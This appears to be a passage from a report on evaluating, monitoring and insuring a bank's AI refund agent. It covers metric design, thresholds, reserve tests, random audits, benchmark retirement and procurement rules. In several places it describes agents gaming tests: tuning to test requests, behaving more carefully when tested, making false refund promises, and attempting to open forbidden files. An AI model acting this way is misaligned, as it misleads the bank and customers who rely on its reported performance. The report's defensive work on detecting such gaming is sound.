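Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They cite a companion study that found little relation between the breadth of cover and the number of publicly recorded incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although the study found no recorded incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Companies may not report drift publicly, so the cover may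 still be useful, but a buyer shouldn't assume that the insurable risks are the most important ones.

### From test results to a premium

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend that insurers use public benchmarks for a first screening and tests designed for the particular system to judge whether it suits its job. They would start the price with

severity × probability × exposure,

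then adjust it for the system's design, the industry and the risk of many clients failing together. Tests under normal conditions help to estimate the probability. Deliberate attacks on the system show how severe a failure could be. Exposure means how much the client uses the system.

For 100,000 requests a year, this calculation gives an expected loss of about $2.5 million for Agent A and $310,000 for Agent B. The bank would therefore learn more from an insurer's quotes for the two agents than from the agents' accuracy. The insurer also has a reason to be careful, because it loses money if it underestimates the loss. Three of the report's contributors, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from this approach. The company maintains a standard that requires certified agents to pass quarterly tests, and developers could learn to game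 those tests like any others.

An expected loss also doesn't show whether failures happen separately or all at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million. The expected total is $10 million. If the failures are independent, the total will rarely exceed $20 million. If all the clients use the same model and could fail together after one faulty update, there is a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply over 80% of the models that businesses use, and they suggest that insurers exclude failures of these underlying models for now. A bank that buys such a policy would still bear the risk of those failures, which is one of its largest.

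Catastrophe bonds might eventually cover shared failures. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for extreme AI risks, partly to push developers to adopt stricter safety standards. Leung and colleagues explain that no such bonds exist because nobody has agreed on what should trigger a payout. If bonds paid out whenever a model went offline, they could cover a day-long outage that caused little loss but not a subtle fault that caused large losses without any interruption. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) gives the CrowdStrike incident, in which a faulty security update crashed computers around the world, as an example of triggers failing to match losses.

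### Losses outside the contract

The calculation for Agents A and B includes only the losses the bank decided to count, but other people may lose money too. If the agent wrongly refunds a genuine card payment, the shop may have to return the money. Suppose this happens in a tenth of the small errors and costs the shop $40 each time. Shops then lose about $0.10 per case with Agent A and $0.24 with Agent B. B is still much cheaper overall, but it is worse for the shops, which have no say in the choice. The bank saves more than $22 per case by choosing B, so it could easily compensate them.

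Dollar totals also treat one person's loss of $5,000 as equal to 500 people losing $10 each. Most people would probably disagree. The formula for judging funds is one way to express how much worse the large loss is. If everyone involved has $6,000 in savings, the single large loss is about 21 times as bad as the 500 small ones with ρ = 3, and about twice as bad with the milder logarithmic version. No test of the agent can show which figure is right, because the choice depends on how much priority the bank gives to the people it harms most.

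Whoever writes the contract usually sets the weights. The bank and the vendor have little reason to include a loss that neither of them bears. Interviews with affected people, as in the context briefs described earlier, can at least reveal such losses before the bank chooses a metric. Customer representatives or a regulator can then challenge the weights. The bank should publish the number of each kind of error alongside the weighted total, so that others can repeat the calculation with their own weights.

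A vendor with $1 million can't pay compensation for $100 million of harm, and once it faces bankruptcy it has no financial reason to prevent the harm from getting worse. The law could require AI companies to carry insurance for harm to outsiders, which would give insurers a financial reason to prevent it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favors a narrow, deep and restrictive requirement for the most advanced AI over a broad, shallow and permissive one. If any cheap policy could satisfy the requirement, the people harmed would still bear most of a very large loss.

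## How should an evaluator combine, protect and retire measures?

The bank now has a score on replayed requests, reviewers' grades of live conversations, customers' ratings, a record of fraud losses and a cheating rate, and these will sometimes conflict. For example, ratings and fraud losses may rise in the same month, so the bank needs to decide in advance which of them determines whether the agent stays live. It also has to keep the measures useful as vendors adapt to them, and drop those that no longer help.

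### Designing a measure before using it

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, lists seven things to look for in a metric: low cost, available data, quick feedback, simplicity, fairness, trust and resistance to corruption. These goals conflict with each other. A hidden test resists gaming but reduces trust. Extra measures cover more of the goal but cost money, and the bank has to work out how a vendor could game each one. A simple metric helps a vendor understand what to improve, but also what to exploit.

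A less familiar option is to decide part of the scoring rule after the evaluation period. The bank could announce five measures but wait until the quarter ends to set their weights or discard one that looks gamed. A vendor that games a measure then risks wasting the effort. But the bank could abuse this freedom to avoid paying a bonus, and the vendor gets its feedback late. Manheim therefore recommends leaving only part of the metric open and letting someone who isn't directly involved decide it.

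The most important property of a measure depends on the decision it informs. A measure used to set a vendor's pay has to be fair and hard to corrupt, even if it arrives slowly, while one that engineers check every morning can be rough as long as it is quick and easy to collect.

Manheim also recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining, before a metric takes effect, how people will game it. If the bank wants to measure the share of disputed payments that the agent decides within two days, it could ask its fraud and complaints staff for the easiest way to raise that figure by 10 percentage points without helping any customers. They might suggest rejecting every difficult claim on the second day, or counting the two days only from when the customer has sent all the documents. The bank can then count from the customer's first message and treat a wrong rejection as a failure.

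The bank shouldn't respond by prescribing every step. If it required the same five documents for every dispute, the agent would demand them even from a customer whose card had obviously been charged twice. When a loophole is too expensive to close, the bank can still use the metric to find problems without tying payments to it.

Manheim supports the method with reasoning and examples but doesn't test whether teams that follow it end up with better metrics. Pre-gaming takes an afternoon, so it is worth trying even though the evidence is modest.

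### Averages, minimums and guardrails

Suppose the bank tests three agents on refunds, explanations and impostors (testers pretending to be another customer). It weights the results 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Agent | Refunds correct | Explanations correct | Impostors stopped | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 97% | 95% | 70% | 93.7% |
| Y | 91% | 94% | 99% | 92.7% |
| Z | 93% | 88% | 99% | 92.1% |

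Agent X has the best average even though it lets in 30 of every 100 impostors. With these weights, an agent that let in every impostor would still average 90% if it did everything else perfectly. Raising the weight on impostors to 14% would put Y ahead of X, but handling refunds well could still make up for poor security. Weights based on losses, as in the comparison of Agents A and B, would work better if the bank knew how often real impostors try to get in.

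An average can also move in the wrong direction when the mix of requests changes. Suppose the agent handles 900 fee requests and 100 disputed payments in one month, and gets 98% of the fee requests and 40% of the disputes right. The next month it improves to 99% and 50%, but handles 700 fee requests and 300 disputes. Its overall success rate falls from 92.2% to 84.3%. Manheim describes the same effect in rankings of education in US states, where some states that looked worse overall served every group of pupils better. The bank should therefore keep the separate figures even if it also reports an average.

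Separate minimum thresholds prevent a strength from hiding a failure. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes them as the default rule for high-risk AI. A system would get a score from 0 to 100 for each of risk (R), alignment with human goals (A), effects on third parties (E), human control (C) and auditability (T). It could operate only if

min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ,

where τ is the threshold for that use and country. The formula needs a small repair, because Saparning defines risk as expected harm, so a high score would be bad. It works once every scale runs from bad to good.

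If the bank requires 90% on refunds, 85% on explanations and 98% on impostors, X fails while Y and Z pass. For safety-critical uses, Saparning also wants the lower end of the confidence interval to clear the threshold. The bank's first agent got 461 of 500 requests right, or 92.2%, but it would narrowly miss a 90% threshold under this rule because its 95% interval runs from about 89.8% to 94.6%. Each extra threshold also gives a good agent another chance to fail through bad luck. An acceptable agent with a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 77% chance of passing all five. The bank should set minimums only for failures it can't accept, and test for those failures on enough cases.

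Some formulas fall between an average and a minimum. Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, uses one to estimate how far a weak spot, such as poor data systems, limits what a company can gain from AI. For two equally weighted scores a and b, the standard version is

combined score = [½a⁻⁵ + ½b⁻⁵]^(−1/5).

Scores of 98% and 40% average 69%, but this formula gives 46%, which is close to the weaker score. The formula is a sensible compromise for an index, but a vendor would find it hard to see why its agent failed, so the bank would lose some of the simplicity that Manheim recommends.

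Thresholds rule out X but don't choose between Y and Z. The bank can choose by naming one main measure and treating the others as guardrails, which only have to meet their minimums. If the main measure is correct refunds, Z wins because it beats Y by 2 points, even though it is 6 points worse on explanations. Having one main measure gives the vendor a clear direction, but it ignores differences above the minimums on the other measures. If choosing Z seems wrong, the bank needed a higher minimum for explanations.

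Guardrails also need enough data. Suppose 2% of 500 customers complain about the old version of a bank's agent and 3% of 500 complain about the new one. Complaints are up by half, but a difference this size could easily be chance, so a rule that blocks only statistically significant worsening would let the new version through. The bank would be safer stating the largest worsening it would accept and requiring evidence that the true change is smaller. To rule out a rise of more than half a percentage point, it would need about 6,000 customers on each version, even if both groups complained at the same 2% rate. It should also compare every version with the first, because six releases that each add half a point would take complaints from 2% to 5%.

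A limit may become a target. Manheim cites Steven Shorrock's example of a cap on the hours airline crews can work. Airlines then tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, and crews may have ended up more overworked than before. A vendor with a complaint rate of 1% and a limit of 3% may similarly conclude that three times as many complaints would be acceptable. The bank should ask the vendor to explain any steady rise in the rate, even below the limit.

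### Measures that share a weakness

Many measures help only if they fail in different ways. Manheim points out that testing pupils in more subjects doesn't stop gaming if they cheat on the tests. The bank would have the same problem if it combined customers' ratings, the resolution rate and the verdict of an AI judge that reads the conversation, because a false promise of a refund could raise all three.

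Suppose k measures have errors with the same standard deviation σ, and each pair of errors has correlation r. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of

σ × √[(1 + (k − 1)r) / k].

If the standard deviation of each measure's error is 10 points, averaging three measures with independent errors reduces it to 5.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging three measures reduces it only to 9.3, and averaging a hundred only to 9.0. The bank would gain more from the account records, because a false promise can't change them.

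The bank could look for weaknesses its measures share by collecting 100 conversations with known faults, such as failed payments and invented deadlines, and recording which measures catch each one. If every measure misses the failed payments, the bank needs evidence from another source. Pre-gaming the whole set of measures can also reveal shared weaknesses, if people look for a single trick that would raise several figures at once.

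Manheim observes that even a crude measure can be worth adding if it covers something the others leave out. For the bank, that could be a rough monthly check of account security.

### Reserve tests and random audits

A reserve test is one that nobody uses for tuning. The bank could set aside 300 requests, chosen at random from the same source as the 500 in its ordinary test, and run them only on a final candidate. If an agent scores 94% on the ordinary test and 88% on the reserve, the 6-point gap is almost three times its standard error, so tuning has probably inflated the ordinary score. A 2-point gap could easily be due to chance.

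The reserve loses value each time it affects a choice. If the bank rejects three versions of the agent for low reserve scores and accepts the fourth, it has started to select for versions that happen to do well on the reserve requests. The bank can slow this loss by telling the vendor only whether the agent passed, then moving the used requests into the ordinary test and drawing new ones.

The bank also has to avoid using the reserve for other purposes. Britain's Year 1 Phonics Check began as a way to identify children at risk of reading problems, but according to Manheim it quickly became a way to grade teachers and schools. If the manager who chose the agent gets a bonus for a high reserve score, the reserve becomes another target.

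Random audits by people can catch problems that automatic measures share and make gaming unprofitable. Suppose the vendor earns $0.99 for each resolved conversation and the bank's reviewers check one in 50. If they recognise every false resolution, the vendor loses money by faking them only when the penalty for each one found exceeds $49.50. If they recognise 80%, the penalty has to exceed about $62. The bank should draw the sample after the month ends, so that nobody can treat the audited conversations differently. A penalty won't stop an agent that exploits a test without the vendor's knowledge, so the bank still has to inspect the logs.

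Manheim notes that people curry favour with those who rate them, and that managers may leak a secret metric when the results reflect on them. To reduce these risks, the bank can hide the vendor's name from human reviewers and keep the people who build, buy or manage the agent away from the scoring.

In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, launched a programme that scores AI models independently of their developers. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, developers submit models to a closed environment, where NIST scores them on unseen data. Organisations can also submit their own data to see how leading models perform on it. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, so a bank can't yet use the programme to test how models handle refunds.

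FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a 600-question chemistry test that NIST's AI centre developed with Scale AI. Scale AI keeps the data hidden, but it also supplies training data to AI developers, so the separation between evaluator and developer is weaker.

### When to retire a measure

Barr tracks AI progress with a basket of public benchmarks and proposes a protocol for replacing them:

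1. Drop a benchmark at the next yearly review if the top five models average more than 90% on it.
2. Replace it with one that is unlike the others in the basket, that an independent laboratory has validated, and whose results correlate with real work.
3. Calculate the index with both baskets for 90 days, then link the two series.

Linking the old and new baskets prevents an artificial jump in the index when one replaces the other. If the old basket gives an index of 1.90 during the overlap and the new one gives 1.20, multiplying the new basket's later values by 1.90/1.20, or about 1.58, continues the series. Statisticians do much the same when they change the basket of goods in a consumer price index. However, if leaked answers inflated the old basket's index, the linked series will be inflated too.

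A rule fixed in advance is valuable because it stops the owner from dropping a test over unwelcome results. But the 90% trigger is a poor choice. Faulty tasks can keep scores from ever reaching 90%. On SWE-bench Verified, they may have capped legitimate scores at about 83.6%, and OpenAI abandoned that benchmark when the best score was 80.9%. Contamination can also inflate scores that are still well below 90%, where the trigger would miss it. And because the trigger uses an average across models, one model at 100% and four at 87% would average 89.6% and keep the benchmark in use.

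A yearly review is also slow. Barr named ARC-AGI-2 as a planned successor in February 2026, when the best listed score was 52.9%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted. That score is from one model, not an average of five, but it leaves little room for progress on the benchmark.

Retiring a safety test once agents score 90% would be a mistake. An agent that stops 99.9% of impostors lets in a tenth as many as one that stops 99%, and the bank needs a test that can detect the difference.

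It makes more sense to retire a measure when it can no longer improve the decision it serves. The bank could stop using a test to compare vendors once the best candidates' scores, high or low, have been within the margin of error of each other for two rounds. It could withdraw test requests as soon as their answers leak, and rewrite the test when the refund policy changes. It could stop paying a bonus on a metric if the gap between that metric and independent reviewers' grades grows by more than 5 points. An easy test can still serve as a minimum requirement, because the bank would want to know if a new version failed requests that every earlier version had handled.

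When the bank replaces a test, it should run the same agent on the old and new versions. If the agent gets 92% on the old test and 85% on the new one, it hasn't become worse. But the bank shouldn't automatically lower its threshold by 7 points. The new requests may be unusually hard, or the old test may have missed errors that were already affecting customers.

### What official rules require

US federal agencies also buy AI from vendors, and their rules call for much of what the bank needs. The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) requires agencies to use data they define themselves for independent evaluations. These data should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to live data. Contracts must allow regular testing, for example every quarter. Agencies may let a vendor do the testing,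 but they must monitor it closely and ask for enough detail for others to verify the results.

The memo also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short. Where feasible, agencies should decide in advance what would make them stop using a system. These are good rules for the bank to copy, though several are only recommendations for agencies.

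Stricter duties apply to "high-impact" uses. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continued monitoring among the minimum practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive them but has to publish the waiver. Agencies can also avoid the duties by classifying a use as not high-impact. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That may be a correct reading of the rules, but agencies have a reason to avoid the high-impact label because it brings extra duties.

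A newer contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, took effect on 19 October 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that the clause lets the government run its own automated assessments of a language model and suspend the model's use at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that degrades performance or weakens safeguards. Such a notice would help the bank only with changes that the vendor knows about and admits.

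Practice may lag behind the rules. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the agencies it reviewed were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, so they could miss useful contract terms on testing.

NIST has published more advice on what to monitor than on how. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They explain that tests before release can't reproduce the variety of real use, and that a model may respond differently to the same input. They describe six kinds of monitoring, which ask whether a system

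- still works as intended
- provides a stable service
- gives people clear, high-quality results
- resists attacks and misuse
- follows the rules that apply to it
- has good effects on people more widely.

The bank can use these as a checklist, but it will have to choose its own metrics. Workshop participants complained that trusted standards were missing and that it was often unclear what to measure, and Rao and colleagues found that suitable measures depend heavily on the use. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance for automated benchmarks until 31 March 2026. Testing in real workflows is closer to what a buyer needs, and FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that NIST's AI centre agreed that same month to help GSA with "hands-on testing within real federal workflows".

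The European Union's AI Act requires risk management, human oversight and monitoring after release for high-risk systems. Saparning objects that the Act's assessments rely on documents and happen only at intervals, so they don't establish whether a system is still fit to operate. The requirements don't apply yet because an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, an agent that only handles refunds may not count as high-risk, so a European bank should decide what to monitor without waiting for a legal requirement.

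### A full set of targets for the bank's agent

The bank can now assign a measure to each decision.

| Decision | Measure | Likely gaming | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which vendors to test | Public benchmarks close to the job, all on one harness | Practice for the type of task; publishing the best of many versions | Shortlist about five and let the bank's own test decide |
| Which requests the agent may handle | Correct refunds and correct explanations, at least 90% each, separately for fees and disputed payments | Tuning to old requests; finding the answers during the test | Reserve requests; answers stored elsewhere; a review of the logs |
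| Whether it may change accounts | Impostors let in and other severe errors | Refusing everyone; taking extra care in obvious tests | Count genuine customers refused; make attacks look like ordinary traffic |
| Whether to raise the $200 limit | Money lost to wrong refunds after 90 days | Rejecting valid claims | Reviewers decide a random sample of rejected claims again |
| Whether staff may use its summaries of larger claims | Share of planted errors that staff catch | Staff learn to spot the planted errors | Use a few varied errors, based on real mistakes |
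| How much to pay the vendor | Customers' problems solved | False promises; hiding the route to staff; splitting one problem into several | Account records; phone calls to a random sample; audits with penalties |
| Whether to release a new version | Correct refunds in a randomised comparison, with guardrails for complaints, false statements and the wait for staff | A small loss in every release | Compare with the first launched version as well as the last one |
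| When to suspend the agent | Severe errors and attempts to open forbidden files | Recording serious incidents as minor | The complaints department classifies incidents; an outside auditor samples the minor ones |

The agent got 98% of fee requests and 40% of disputed payments right. With separate minimums, the bank can let it handle fees, provided it passes the other tests, and send disputed payments to staff.

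Severe errors take priority over everything else in the table. If ratings and fraud losses rise in the same month, the evaluator uses the losses to decide whether the agent stays live, and reviewers use the ratings only to choose extra conversations to read. Most of the vendor's pay should be fixed, because a large bonus for solved problems could lead the vendor to put less effort into account security.

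Each measure also needs an owner outside the project and a regular review, perhaps every six months. A bank can manage this work, since reading 200 random conversations a month at six minutes each takes 20 hours. A small company could begin with the rows on permitted requests, account changes and suspension. It could also pay its vendor a flat fee rather than a fee per resolution, so that it doesn't have to audit resolutions.
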